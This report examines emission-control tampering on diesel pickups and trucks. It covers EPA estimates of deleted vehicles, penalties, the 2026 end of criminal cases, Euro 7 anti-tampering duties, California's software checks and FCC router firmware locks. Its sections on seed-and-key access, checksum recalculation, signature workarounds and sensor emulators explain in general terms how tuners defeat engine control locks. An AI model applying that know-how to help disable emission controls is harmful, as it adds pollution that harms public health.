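Owners have several reasons to remove the controls anyway. Recirculated exhaust leaves soot in the intake, filters clog, and a repair outside the warranty can cost thousands of dollars. Without the filter, exhaust flows more freely, and an engine that no longer has to meet an emission limit can produce more power or use less fuel. The EPA lists savings on maintenance and better performance as motives, but gives no figures for either. Its sales data suggest that about half of the trucks had lost their controls by the age of three, when many would still have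 been under warranty, so repair bills are unlikely to be the whole explanation. These ages are rough, because the EPA estimated them from each product's year of sale and the average model year of the trucks it fitted.

Federal rules gave owners another motive to tamper. So that drivers keep buying diesel exhaust fluid, the engine control unit reduces the truck's power or top speed, known as a derate, when the fluid tank runs dry or the system develops certain faults. Similarly, under Europe's moped rules, an altered intake should leave the engine malfunctioning. But a bad sensor can also trigger a derate in an unaltered truck with a full tank. An owner who has lost a day's work this way may well decide that the whole system is more trouble than it is worth.

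A delete is the removal of these controls together with a software change that lets the engine run without them. The hardware is mostly simple, such as a hollow "straight pipe" that replaces the filter and catalyst. With the original software, the control unit detects the missing parts, turns on the warning light and may slow the truck, so the owner also needs a "tune", a replacement software file that alters the engine's settings and overrides the diagnostics. In EPA tests, a tune could triple nitrogen oxide emissions even with the filters and catalysts still in place. With all the controls removed, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 30 to 300 times as high and those of soot and other particles 15 to 40 times as high, depending on the driving cycle.

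### An estimate from sales records

Because almost every delete needs a tune, the EPA's analysts could estimate the number of trucks from sales of tunes. Tune makers usually lock each copy to one vehicle by asking for its identification number, so the analysts assumed that each sale meant one deleted truck. The lock presumably protects the tune maker's revenue, but it also made the trade easier to count. (The people who publish stripped AI models for free have no such reason to limit copying.)

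The analysts studied pickups weighing between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds fully loaded, and counted only full deletes. Over about five years of investigations, the agency had identified 57 product lines for deleting these trucks' emission controls and obtained sales figures for 45. The records confirmed 352,109 deletes between 2009 and 2019. For 27 of the lines, the figures came from distributors who had handled only some of the sales. The analysts assumed that those distributors accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, depending on how many other websites sold the product, and scaled up the figures to reach an estimate of 557,478 trucks.

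The EPA calculated its figure of 15% by dividing this number by the 3.8 million diesel trucks of that size, from model year 2003 or later, registered in the United States in 2016. The confirmed deletes alone make up 9%.

The analysts estimated the pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by the miles each was likely to drive after its delete and by the extra emissions per mile. Where they had no test results for a tampered truck, they used the official figures for older engines certified without the controls, which were lower than test results. They estimated about 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over the trucks' remaining lives, or roughly a ton per truck. Trucks with selective catalytic reduction made up 37% of the deletes but 58% of the excess. Deleting a more effective control therefore adds more pollution.

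Sales records tend to give a lower bound because they leave out sales that investigators have not found. The estimate excludes the 12 product lines without data, unknown sellers, partial deletes and every other kind of vehicle. The EPA also notes that some firms kept their dealings off their books, and it explicitly declined to present the result as a national rate of tampering.

Only the confirmed count is close to a lower bound. The headline figure of more than 550,000 includes about 205,000 trucks estimated from the analysts' guesses about market share. Even a confirmed sale does not prove that the buyer installed the tune, and the 15% comes from comparing eleven years of sales with the trucks registered in a single year. These problems could make the estimate too high. They are probably smaller than the omissions, but nobody has checked the figure against a random sample of trucks on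 the road, as the EPA's earlier surveys tried to do for cars.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* gives a much higher estimate. Gerhart, an analyst in that office, says that "no one really knows" how widespread the problem is, but that the true rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks. This figure allows for partial tampering, other types of truck and sellers that the EPA has not identified. It came from one member of the enforcement staff, and Gerhart gives no calculation behind it, so it is best read as an informed guess about the upper end.

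The interviewer in the same podcast said the deleted pickups produce about 75% of emissions from all diesel trucks. The EPA's totals give roughly that share, but only for nitrogen oxides from pickups of the size the agency studied.

A later case makes the EPA's 2020 estimate look low. Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina had a part in selling or installing more than 250,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2019. According to Guillén (2026) in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, the EPA estimated in 2024 that these devices polluted as much as 11 million extra vehicles would. That is more than the 9.7 million the agency estimated in 2020 for all the deleted pickups in its study, although the two calculations may define a vehicle differently, and Rudolf's devices may have gone into trucks outside that study.

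Rates also differed greatly between states. The analysts estimated that owners had deleted the emission controls on about 26% of the newer trucks in North Dakota, but under 3% of those in California. California inspects diesel pickups and requires approval of modified parts before they can be sold there, so the difference fits the pattern in the earlier surveys. But the state figures come from invoices in 18 enforcement cases. A seller who feared California's regulators could have refused orders from that state, and the analysts would then have missed any trucks whose owners bought tunes from other sellers.

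### What sellers paid

Federal enforcement has concentrated on the businesses that make, sell and install defeat devices. There are far fewer of these businesses than truck owners, and the EPA has no power to take an individual tampered truck off the road. In 2020 the EPA made stopping the trade a national priority, under a program that ran through the 2023 fiscal year. The EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* page lists 172 civil cases in that time, with penalties totalling $55.5 million. There were also 17 criminal cases, which led to a total of 54 months of prison time.

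Penalties per device were often tiny, although in 2020 the law allowed up to $4,819 for each defeat device. The EPA (2020) announced settlements that March with three sellers in Washington state and Idaho, and the EPA's *Xtreme Diesel Performance, LLC, Clean Air Act Settlement* (2021) covers a larger dealer in New Jersey. The table compares these with two cases from Guillén's account, in which a court also convicted the seller. The last column shows the penalty per device.

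| Seller | Devices | Penalty | Penalty per device | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviant Race Parts | 34,915 | $40,000 | about $1 | EPA |
| Alligator Diesel Performance | 31,543 | $90,000 | about $3 | EPA |
| Diesel Power Products | 5,663 | $50,800 | about $9 | EPA |
| Xtreme Diesel Performance | 27,000 | $1.125 million | about $42 | EPA |
| Aaron Rudolf and company | 250,000 | $10 million, civil and criminal | about $40 | Guillén |
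| Matt Geouge | 14,000 | $1.3 million, civil | about $93 | Guillén |

The EPA reduced the first four penalties because the companies, including Deviant and Alligator, which shared owners and premises, could not afford to pay more. To deter a seller, fines have to exceed what the seller earned, and that money may be gone by the time a case settles. Xtreme Diesel settled in 2021 over devices it had sold or offered between 2015 and 2017. Fines in the criminal cases could also be small compared with what the business made. One company belonging to Barry Pierce of Idaho took in $14 million in 2018 and part of 2019. Pierce and his retail businesses had to pay $1 million, and he was sentenced to four months in prison. Jonathan Achtemeier of New Jersey, whose company made $5 million in gross profits from deletes over about four years, was fined $25,000 and also sentenced to four months. For sellers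 like these, prison was probably harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

Besides imposing a fine, Xtreme Diesel's settlement required the company to stop selling at least 263 products, destroy its remaining stock, and refuse technical support and warranty claims for devices it had already sold. It also barred the company from selling the designs. The EPA estimated that this would prevent the sale of about 11,000 illegal products a year. That estimate holds only if Xtreme Diesel's customers did not switch to another supplier, and it seems likely that some did, because the trade has dozens of tune makers and many online dealers.

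The Inspector General could not determine whether the initiative had reduced tampering. Of the 25 targets due in the 2021 fiscal year, 16 were unmet or too vague to measure, partly because the pandemic had disrupted inspections and training. When evaluators asked how the agency confirmed its successes, the initiative's chairman pointed out that defeat devices had become harder to find through search engines. This may show that the open trade had shrunk, but sellers can also move to private channels. The Inspector General recommended measures tied to compliance rates and suggested using the half-million deleted pickups as a baseline. The EPA rejected these measures, and its enforcement office argued that the effects of enforcement are hard to measure.

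The government also tried to hold a marketplace responsible. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued eBay on the EPA's behalf, alleging that the site had sold, offered or caused the sale of more than 340,000 defeat devices. eBay relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The government argued that eBay did much more than display listings, because it promoted items, handled payments and took a share of each sale.

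In September 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the case, *United States v. eBay*. The judge held that eBay did not contribute to whatever was illegal about a listing, because it offered the same services for legal and illegal goods. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but this one was a serious setback for a strategy of pursuing a few large intermediaries instead of many small sellers. Platforms that host AI models raise a similar question.

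### The end of criminal cases

On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered federal prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices and not to start new ones. CBS News, which had seen the memo, reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. Guillén (2026) noted the next day, in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*, that the government could still seek civil penalties.

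The tampering ban itself carries only civil penalties, so prosecutors had used another part of the Clean Air Act, which makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device "required to be maintained" under the Act. They argued that a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system was such a device. Tracy Coiteux, a shop owner convicted by a jury, argued on appeal that the law did not require anyone to maintain it. Blanche adopted this theory. According to CBS News, career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, arguing that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as when new. The government dropped the Coiteux case while the appeal was pending, so the appeals court never settled the question. A later administration could therefore take the opposite view and start prosecuting again.

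The change also helped sellers whose cases were over. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its remaining criminal fines. The law firm Sidley (2026), which represented the company, reported that the government had not opposed the request. Rudolf and the company will therefore pay less than the $10 million in the table.

In November 2025, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. On July 3, 2026, he pardoned nine more people by Guillén's count, although CBS News' *Trump announces pardons for pollution violators prosecuted for "fixing their car"* gave the number that day as six. Trump's phrase "fixing their car" describes these cases poorly. One of the nine, Tim Clancy, had tampered with at least 13 trucks belonging to his own logistics company. The others, including Rudolf,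 Geouge, Pierce and Achtemeier, had mostly sold devices or deleted controls for customers. Many of those convicted have a more serious defence, that their customers could not afford to repair the original systems. The pardons also undid convictions from a campaign against tampering that the EPA had started during Trump's first term.

Much less changed for people who repair their own vehicles. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), directed the EPA to clarify what individuals may do to their emission systems "consistent with the Clean Air Act". It also asked the agency to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore a vehicle to its original configuration. Neither the memorandum nor the guidance that followed makes deletes legal, and Arnold & Porter concluded that the two added little,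 because the 1974 policy already permitted such repairs and the EPA's 2020 policy already focused on companies.

The guidance may have more effect on makers. The EPA (2026) stated on July 1 that manufacturers must give the public the same repair information they give their own service centres. In February it had told makers of farm and other off-road equipment that they could no longer cite the Clean Air Act to justify restricting repair tools or software. Owners need some of this access to fix broken emission controls, but it can also make the controls easier to remove. The makers had an interest in exaggerating that risk, since repair restrictions send customers to their own dealers.

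### Ending the forced slowdowns

In August 2025 the EPA also asked manufacturers to revise the software in existing vehicles so that faults in the diesel exhaust fluid system would cause far less severe slowdowns. In March 2026 it told them that they could replace the urea quality sensors, which were producing false alarms, with sensors that measure nitrogen oxides. This was a sensible change because it reduced the burden on honest owners while still checking whether the emission control worked.

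On July 9, 2026, the EPA went further and proposed replacing the slowdowns with warnings on all new on-road and off-road engines, according to its *Proposed Rule* (2026) fact sheet. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's summary, *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), a truck with a fault would show a continuous visible signal and sound an alarm for 90 seconds at set intervals. The existing slowdowns could continue through the 2028 model year, and makers could keep any that protect the engine from damage. New designs would also have to cope with fluid of varying quality and restore its flow within a set time after freezing. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

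Removing the slowdowns would take away one reason for a delete, much as fuel injection removed the reason to adjust a carburettor. But fuel injection also kept emissions low, whereas a truck without slowdowns can run with an empty urea tank. A driver who ignores the warnings saves the cost of the fluid and has no need to buy a tune. Federal rules treat running without urea as tampering, but no seller would have a record of it. Deletes could therefore become rarer while pollution rises.

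Eight environmental groups made a similar objection in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They called the slowdowns the main way to make sure trucks comply. They calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 would be 2.4 to 4.3 million tons higher, and that if 20% did, the increase would be about ten times as large. Both shares are assumptions, and nobody knows how many drivers would ignore an alarm. But the groups also make a strong complaint about the EPA, which they say did not try to measure the effect of removing the slowdowns in its own analysis. The EPA states that its proposal keeps nearly 90% of the reductions expected from the 2023 rule.

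The same proposal would cancel longer emissions warranties that were due to start with the 2027 model year. Van Ness Feldman explains that earlier administrations had sought longer warranties partly to prevent tampering, because an owner with free repairs has less reason to pay for a delete. The EPA estimates that its proposal would save up to $6,000 per new truck, but it concedes that higher operating costs would offset much of the saving from shorter warranties. Those costs would include repairs to emission controls, which are one of the main reasons owners removed the controls.

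States can fill some of the gap, because the Clean Air Act does not stop them from regulating vehicles already in use. They can refuse to register a truck that fails inspection, which the EPA cannot do. Van Ness Feldman expects state inspections to require drivers to deal with any fluid warning before registration. That would again give owners some reason to keep the system working, but only in states that inspect diesel trucks. The Inspector General found that laws and programs varied from state to state, and some states told its evaluators that they lacked the legal authority to act.

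## Engine chip tuning and the locks on control units

Chip tuning is changing the software or data in an engine control unit to alter the engine's performance. A driver who wants more power from an intact car needs the same access to the unit as someone doing a diesel delete, which works only if the truck's software is changed too. The unit uses stored tables, called maps, to set how much fuel to inject and when. Makers choose cautious values for these tables because the engine has to survive poor fuel, extreme weather and neglect, and sometimes because they sell one engine at several power levels.

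Tuning for power alone may do little harm. *Tampering of environmental protection systems on vehicles* (Vermeulen, Kontses and colleagues, 2023) left it out of its study of the European market because emissions don't rise much at first if the original catalysts and filters stay in place. But the same workshops sell both power tuning and "deletes", which remove or disable emissions controls, and they often use the same tools for both. A lock that keeps tuners out of the software therefore obstructs both.

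### From swapped chips to signed software

In many control units of the 1980s, the maps were on a memory chip that a mechanic could pull out of a socket. The main protections were the casing and the difficulty of working out what the numbers meant. Tuners copied the chip, found the values for fuel and ignition, and sold chips with those values changed. Once an expert had found the values, fitting an altered chip took very little skill. Makers began soldering chips to the circuit board or sealing them in resin, so swapping one required proper tools and could ruin the unit.

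Makers then adopted flash memory, which a technician can rewrite without removing it. This let dealers correct software faults through the diagnostic port, a socket inside the car. Determann and Perens (2017) point out in *Open Cars* that California originally required these ports for emission control, and that they came to give outsiders access to the car's systems. Tuners no longer had to open the control unit, and owners could restore the original software before visiting the dealer.

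To control who could use the port, makers added challenge-and-response access, usually called "seed and key". The control unit sends the connected tool a number, the seed, and unlocks only if the tool returns the right answer, the key. Both work out the key with the same secret calculation. This stops someone who has a cable but not the secret. But the secret has to be in the control units, and often in the dealers' tools, where a skilled person can find it. Once one tuner had recovered it, toolmakers could build it into products that buyers could use without knowing about it.

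Checksums protect the unit's memory by detecting changes to the stored data. A checksum is a number calculated from that data, and if it doesn't match the recorded value, the unit won't run or reports a fault. In a very simple version that adds the values together, 12, 30 and 8 have a checksum of 50. Changing 30 to 35 makes it 55, which exposes the change unless the tuner also replaces the recorded 50 with 55. Checksums are good at catching accidents, such as an interrupted update, but anyone who knows the formula can recalculate them, and tuning software came to do this automatically.

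Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because the maker signs each software file with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the control unit checks the signature with a public key that can't create signatures. A tuner who reads everything in the unit still can't sign an altered file. Secure hardware supports the check by keeping keys in a protected part of the processor, testing the software every time the unit starts, and disabling the connections that engineers use during development.

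Tuners responded to signatures by looking for mistakes in how makers had implemented them. Some replaced the whole control unit with an unlocked one. Others left the software alone and fed the unit false sensor signals, because signatures only verify that the software came from the maker. These methods took more skill to develop, or more expensive parts, than swapping a socketed chip had.

The newest locks seem to hold for a while. Vermeulen and colleagues found hardly any tampering products for the latest generation of vehicles, but plenty for the generation before. *The market of cheating devices and testing matrix* (van den Meiracker and Vermeulen, 2020) reports that, according to workshops, tuners needed "some years" to find a reliable way into a new model. One workshop expected future systems to be so secure that breaking them would be less profitable. These are the impressions of a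 few people in the trade. The researchers, working for the EU-funded DIAS project, contacted seven workshops without revealing their purpose, and only two gave detailed information.

A delay of some years also helps less than it seems to, because the lock is strongest while most owners have no reason to break it. Europeans disable emission controls mainly to avoid paying for repairs, and the risk of a clogged or damaged particulate filter in a car rises after about 150,000 km. By then the warranty has usually ended and tuners have had time to break the lock.

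### Why one break serves a whole model line

A maker may fit the same control unit to hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and suppliers such as Bosch sell closely related units to several makers. Vehicles with the same unit and software version store the same values in the same places, and often share the same access secret. A tuner who gets into one can therefore get into all of them, and a file altered for one will usually run in the others.

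If breaking the lock costs F, each installation costs c, and N owners use the modification, the average cost per vehicle is F/N + c. If the break costs €100,000 and each installation costs €100, the average is €10,100 with ten customers and €110 with 10,000. Making the lock ten times as expensive to break would raise the average for 10,000 customers only to €200. To deter owners of a popular model, a maker would have to raise the cost of each installation or make the lock so expensive to break that nobody tries.

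Tuners' accounts to van den Meiracker and Vermeulen fit this arithmetic. Workshops received most requests for cars with Bosch units, and most threads on the tuning forums the researchers visited were about Bosch systems. Less common units attracted less effort and so remained harder to modify. Tuners also favoured models with a common fault that was expensive to repair.

The forums spread each break further. Members exchange or sell files that are ready to install, and those who contribute more gain access to more of the collection. Commercial toolmakers do the same for money. Vermeulen and colleagues collected these European prices, which exclude the cost of fitting a device:

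| What the customer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| A simple part that shifts one sensor's reading | A few euros to €35 |
| A device that sends false signals | Usually €300–500 |
| Reprogramming by a workshop | €150 for one job, up to €900 for several on a truck |
| A reprogramming tool for non-professionals | €100–1,500 |
| A single altered file | About €300 |
| A year's access to all of a provider's files | €30,000 |

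The last price came from one workshop. At the workshop rates in the table, such a subscription would pay for itself after 34 to 200 jobs. For the owner, removing a particulate filter cost less than replacing it. Dutch firms charged €300 to €650 to remove a car's filter and adjust the software, while a new filter cost €1,200 on average.

Makers can weaken this pattern by giving every vehicle its own keys, so that a key extracted from one car won't unlock another. But the program that checks the keys is still the same in every car, so a flaw in it affects the whole model line.

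Manufacturers also leave some ways to modify their products for business reasons. An agricultural mechanic told the researchers that manufacturers give dealers software to reprogram engine and exhaust control units because farm machines are so often customised. For a few euros, Volkswagen sold a plate that blocks exhaust gas recirculation in industrial engines, and car owners discussed the part on a forum.

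### The European duty to deter reprogramming

Since about 2000, European emission rules have required any vehicle with an emission control computer to have features that deter modification, except where the maker authorises it. Makers must seal removable memory chips or protect them electronically. Reprogrammable units need stronger protection, including a write lock that opens only through a computer the maker operates elsewhere, although authorities can accept other methods that protect the unit adequately. Makers can also ask for an exemption for vehicles unlikely to need protection. The criteria include roughly what a tuner would consider: whether performance chips are already on sale, how fast the car could be, and how many the maker expects to sell.

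No survey measured how many cars had altered software before and after this duty, so its effect on the rate of tampering is unknown. The trade in tampering clearly continued, since by 2020 hundreds of European companies were offering to disable exhaust gas recirculation and change the software to match.

Prices suggest that better diagnostics helped make tampering harder. For cars from roughly the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, van den Meiracker and Vermeulen found recirculation removal kits for €5 to €100 that needed no software change. For cars from about 2004 onward, the job usually cost €175 to €300, because the car would detect a blocked valve and turn on a warning light unless someone also altered the software. The software lock also added to the cost, and such a lock matters much more when the software can detect missing parts.

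### False signals in truck exhausts

Truck operators have a stronger motive to tamper than most car owners because they pay for urea solution, sold in Europe as AdBlue, throughout a truck's life. A 2017 German television documentary, which van den Meiracker and Vermeulen summarise, put the cost at about €1,500 a year for a truck driving 100,000 km. Camion Pro, a trade association that took part in the programme, said the annual profit on a truck rarely exceeded €6,000.

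An emulator is a small electronic device that sends false signals to a vehicle's control system. It can imitate a working exhaust system after urea dosing has stopped, or report conditions in which the system is designed to stop dosing. The rules allow some of these exceptions. For instance, urea solution freezes in cold weather, and emission controls need not work in extreme heat, so a false temperature reading can make a legitimate temporary exception permanent.

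A fake signal has to agree with many other readings to be convincing. Applus+ IDIADA's *Emissions Tampering* (2021), a laboratory report on a heavy truck fitted with a urea emulator, shows an exhaust system with sensors for the level and temperature of the urea fluid, and for temperature and nitrogen oxides before and after the catalyst. More sensors make it easier for the control unit to detect a contradiction, but they also leave the owner with more parts to repair, and a broken nitrogen oxide sensor is a common reason to buy an emulator.

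In some trucks one module controls both urea dosing and the cleaning of the particulate filter. An emulator that shuts down the module also stops the cleaning, so the filter clogs unless the owner removes it. Combining the controls makes tampering more expensive, but if the owner goes ahead anyway, the truck emits more soot as well as more nitrogen oxides.

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency began looking for emulators at five roadside sites in August 2017. By the end of November its examiners had found devices in 293 of 3,735 trucks, or 7.8%. By the end of the following April the total was 388 in just over 10,000 trucks, or 3.8%, which means the rate in the later checks alone was about 1.5%. Operators may have removed their devices once they heard about the checks, or examiners may have started with the most suspicious trucks and then widened the search, and the figures don't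 show which. Over the whole period, examiners found devices in 6.0% of British trucks and 2.1% of foreign ones, although much of the publicity in Germany had blamed Eastern European hauliers.

Researchers at Heidelberg University followed 141 trucks on German roads and measured the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust plumes. About 20% exceeded the researchers' thresholds. Environmental Action Germany, the campaign group that commissioned the study, blamed hauliers for deliberately cutting costs, but plume measurements can't distinguish a disabled emission control from a broken one. Some trucks may have had controls that were both broken and disabled. When inspectors removed tampering devices at the roadside, they often found that the original system was faulty, which was probably why the operator had bought the device.

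Emulators were also becoming easier for police to detect, while reprogramming leaves no added device for an officer to find. According to van den Meiracker and Vermeulen, easier detection was one reason the trade moved to reprogramming, along with the problems emulators caused in the vehicle's other diagnostic messages.

Dutch inspectors had the same difficulty when they tried to find missing car filters by eye, because the filter sits inside a metal casing that looks much the same from below when empty. They began looking for the filter at periodic inspections in May 2018, after reporters hired nine vans from a rental company and found that it had removed the filter from seven. In the first year inspectors caught 397 vehicles, while TNO, the institute that had tested the mopeds, estimated that at least 20,000 were driving without a filter.

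### What DIAS bought and tested

The DIAS researchers also ordered 35 tampering products and received 32. They examined them on the bench and tried a selection on cars, trucks and mobile machinery. According to DIAS's *Final newsletter*, half of the devices and services in its tests triggered fault codes, a warning light or a forced slowdown.

Some products failed completely. One emulator broke during installation, and a filter emulator for a passenger car never worked, even after the seller suggested changes. Reprogramming worked better. On one truck it stopped urea dosing and allowed the researchers to remove the filter, although it left a fault code for exhaust gas recirculation. On a car it caused similar codes until the supplier sent a corrected file. A diligent supplier can therefore make a failed product work, so the 50% figure probably understates what a persistent customer could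 achieve. The figure also doesn't represent the whole market, because the researchers chose products that seemed to pose the greatest environmental risk.

The number of vehicles involved is much less certain. Vermeulen and colleagues estimated from roadside inspections that up to 10% of EU trucks had disabled controls, but said there was no comparable information for cars. The newsletter, which also used remote measurements of exhaust, gives "up to 10%" for recent vehicles in general. DIAS calculated that tampering would add 3.7 million tonnes of nitrogen oxides between 2022 and 2050, an increase of about 20%, and cause 26,000 premature deaths. Those totals depend on an assumed rate of tampering, and DIAS presents them as the most that regulation could prevent, by ending tampering completely.

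DIAS then built its own defences. Its *Newsletter 2* describes a control unit with signed software, secure updates and a check at start-up. Other measures protected the messages between components, compared sensor readings to check that they were plausible, and could report suspected tampering to the authorities. One version of the diagnostics ran partly on remote servers so engineers could update the checks as new tampering methods appeared.

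Independent experts attacked a prototype truck at two hacking events, the second in Rotterdam in March 2022. According to the final DIAS newsletter, no critical vulnerabilities remained. DIAS reasonably kept the detailed results confidential because they could help tuners, so outsiders can't judge how hard the experts tried or what they found. A short event is also a weaker test than the market, where many tuners can spend years on a truck model and earn money if they succeed. The result shows that a maker can close the weaknesses tuners were using around 2020, but not how long such a truck would resist tampering once thousands of owners wanted it unlocked.

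### Euro 7 and cybersecurity rules

Euro 7, a European Union regulation, replaces the older duty with a broader one. Makers must minimise weaknesses that could lead to tampering with any of ten listed systems, including the control units and the fuel and urea injection. They must also prevent, "to the fullest extent possible", anyone from exploiting those weaknesses, judged by the best knowledge available at type approval. The anti-tampering measures must be impossible to deactivate for as long as the vehicle is in use.

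Makers show that they comply partly by signing a declaration. The European Commission's draft technical annexes pair this declaration with a list of threats, methods of attack and possible defences, so that makers and authorities can discuss something more specific than "the fullest extent possible". The duty to fix weaknesses after sale matters because a lock that looked adequate at approval may fail three years later.

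The regulation also tries to stop makers from using security as an excuse to exclude competitors. A maker may not withhold the information or tools needed to develop and fit compatible replacement parts unless it can show that withholding them is a proportionate response to the risk of tampering. Some of the same information may also help a tuner.

Vehicles must also monitor their own exhaust and detect emissions of at least 2.5 times the limit. The results they send over the air are anonymous, and authorities use them to check whole vehicle types, so they can't use them to find one owner's truck. Finding that truck still depends on inspections. On December 2, 2026, negotiators reached a provisional deal to update the inspection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026).

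Euro 7 began to apply to new types of cars and vans on November 29, 2026, as Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported. A year later it will cover all new cars and vans except those from small makers, which have until July 2030. For trucks and buses, the regulation's start dates are May 29, 2028 for new types and May 29, 2029 for most new vehicles.

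The dates for heavy vehicles may slip. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 three committees of the European Parliament backed a delay to pollution limits for trucks, with a vote of the full Parliament due in December. CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, opposes a proposed 18-month postponement in its statement *Delaying Euro 7 costs €200 million a month*. Its members have invested in the technology and want to start selling it. If the postponement also covers the anti-tampering rules, the vehicles with the best-documented tampering problem in Europe will get those rules last. There is no evidence yet on whether the anti-tampering rules work on any vehicle.

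Makers of mopeds and motorcycles will also have to protect them against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025) extends UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, to two- and three-wheelers and light four-wheelers. ACEM (2025), the motorcycle makers' association, gives the dates as December 11, 2027 for new types and June 11, 2029 for existing ones. Makers must run a management system that identifies and reduces security risks during development, production and use. They must also test their security measures regularly and report on them every year.

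The existing moped rules already require makers to protect the control unit's software, but they focus on the design at approval. R155 also covers the period after the sale. However, it deals mostly with attackers who threaten the vehicle and its user, and a maker could manage that risk well while doing little about a rider who wants to go faster. R155 will help against owner tampering mainly where the signed software and protected keys that stop attackers also stop owners.

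The extension leaves out mopeds designed to be pedalled, a group that includes fast electric bicycles. These mopeds instead fall under the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products, which also covers ordinary electric bicycles. Pedalled mopeds make up about 3% of what most bicycle makers offer, and ordinary electric bicycles make up the other 97%. The Commission considered it disproportionate to make the same firms follow two sets of rules for nearly identical machines.

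### Checking the software instead of locking it

California has tried to detect altered software rather than prevent it. A vehicle's computer can report a calibration ID, which is the maker's name for its software, and a calibration verification number, which is a checksum calculated from that software. *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*, from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, which runs the state's Smog Check inspections, explains that changing the program changes the verification number, so it no longer matches the ID. An inspector can compare the number with a list without having to find the change or know what it does.

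SEMA, the trade association for makers of specialty car parts, states that the bureau had the authority to run the check from 2013 and began collecting the numbers for that list from inspected vehicles in 2015. It started failing vehicles on July 19, 2021. Before then, inspectors had found software changes difficult or impossible to detect, according to the bureau's *Illegal Software Modifications Detected During Smog Check Inspections*.

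Software passes if it came from the vehicle's maker or the California Air Resources Board approved it. Autoblog's *California smog check will now look for modified ECU software* (2021) notes that anything else fails, even if nobody shows that it increases emissions. This is harsh on owners whose tunes are harmless, but it makes the test quick and hard to dispute. The owner of a vehicle that fails has to take it to a licensed repair shop before it can pass. Disputed results go to a state referee, according to Bureau of Automotive Repair slides from July 2021.

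The bureau expected the check to fail only 5 to 10 vehicles a day, among roughly a million inspections a month, according to SEMA Action Network's *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles*. That is about one vehicle in every 3,000 to 7,000. We can't tell from a forecast how many vehicles have failed since 2021, and even a count would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that few Californians drive with altered software, or that most of those who do will restore the original before the test.

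The obvious response is to restore the original software before Smog Check, which comes every two years. An owner with the right tool can do this at home, with less work than a motorcyclist needs to refit the legal exhaust. Reprogramming usually clears the results of the car's self-tests, so the owner has to drive for a while before the computer is ready for inspection. The check works better against owners who have removed a truck's filter and catalyst, because they would have to refit the hardware as well as restore the software.

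Legal tuning companies could also respond by getting their products approved. SEMA did not publicly fight the check, and it worked with the bureau to keep approved tunes from failing by mistake. Approval requires testing and fees, but a company's customers can then pass inspection, unlike those of an unapproved competitor. It is not known how many companies have changed their products for this reason.

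A more basic weakness of the verification number is that the computer being checked calculates it. A tuner who controls enough of the software could make the computer report the original number, much as tuners learned to correct the older checksums. Secure hardware can prevent this by keeping the calculation out of the tuner's reach, but detection then relies partly on the kind of lock it was meant to replace. The number also can't detect an emulator, because a truck receiving false signals may still be running the software its maker installed. Measuring the exhaust from outside avoids both problems, although an inspector then has to work out whether a truck with high emissions has been modified or is just broken.

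## Firmware locks: Wi-Fi routers, drones and the right to change one's own device

A signature check on an engine control unit rejects every file the maker did not sign, even if its changes are harmless. In the United States, similarly broad locks turned a narrow rule about radio interference into a dispute over whether people may change the software on their own Wi-Fi routers.

### Why a radio regulator cares about router software

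Firmware is software stored in a device to run its hardware. In a Wi-Fi router, it sets the router's transmission frequency and power, and the permitted levels differ between countries. As the telecoms-law site CommLawBlog (2016) explains, makers sell the same hardware everywhere instead of building a separate model for each country. They choose the country with a setting, which used to be a physical switch and is now software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, accepted this as long as users could not easily reach the setting.

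The setting became more important when Wi-Fi devices began using the 5 GHz band, part of which airports use for weather radar. A device on those channels has to check for radar and change channels when it detects any. Some devices didn't do this and interfered with the radars. CommLawBlog attributes some, and perhaps all, of these cases to illegal modifications that turned off radar detection and may also have raised the power. The FCC's fines for such interference went mostly to wireless internet companies, whose outdoor transmitters can reach a radar much more easily than an indoor router can. The rule that followed covered indoor routers as well as outdoor transmitters.

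### How a rule about radio settings locked whole routers

In March 2014 the FCC required makers of 5 GHz devices to add security features against reprogramming. The rule, as quoted in Channel Futures' *FCC Rules Endanger Open Source Wireless Router Firmware*, requires them to stop third parties from making a device operate outside the parameters of its certification. Changing a router's firewall or menus does not do that. The FCC also exempted devices already installed, for as long as the equipment lasted.

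The trouble began with the FCC's guidance for makers seeking device approval. *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2015) told them to show that "only properly authenticated software is loaded and operating the device" and to describe in detail how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". Owners install DD-WRT in place of the original firmware to get features or updates that the maker doesn't offer. The prpl Foundation (2015) reported that FCC officials said the guidance had to be read in the context of the rules. But makers still had to answer the question about DD-WRT, and the simplest acceptable answer was that nobody could install it.

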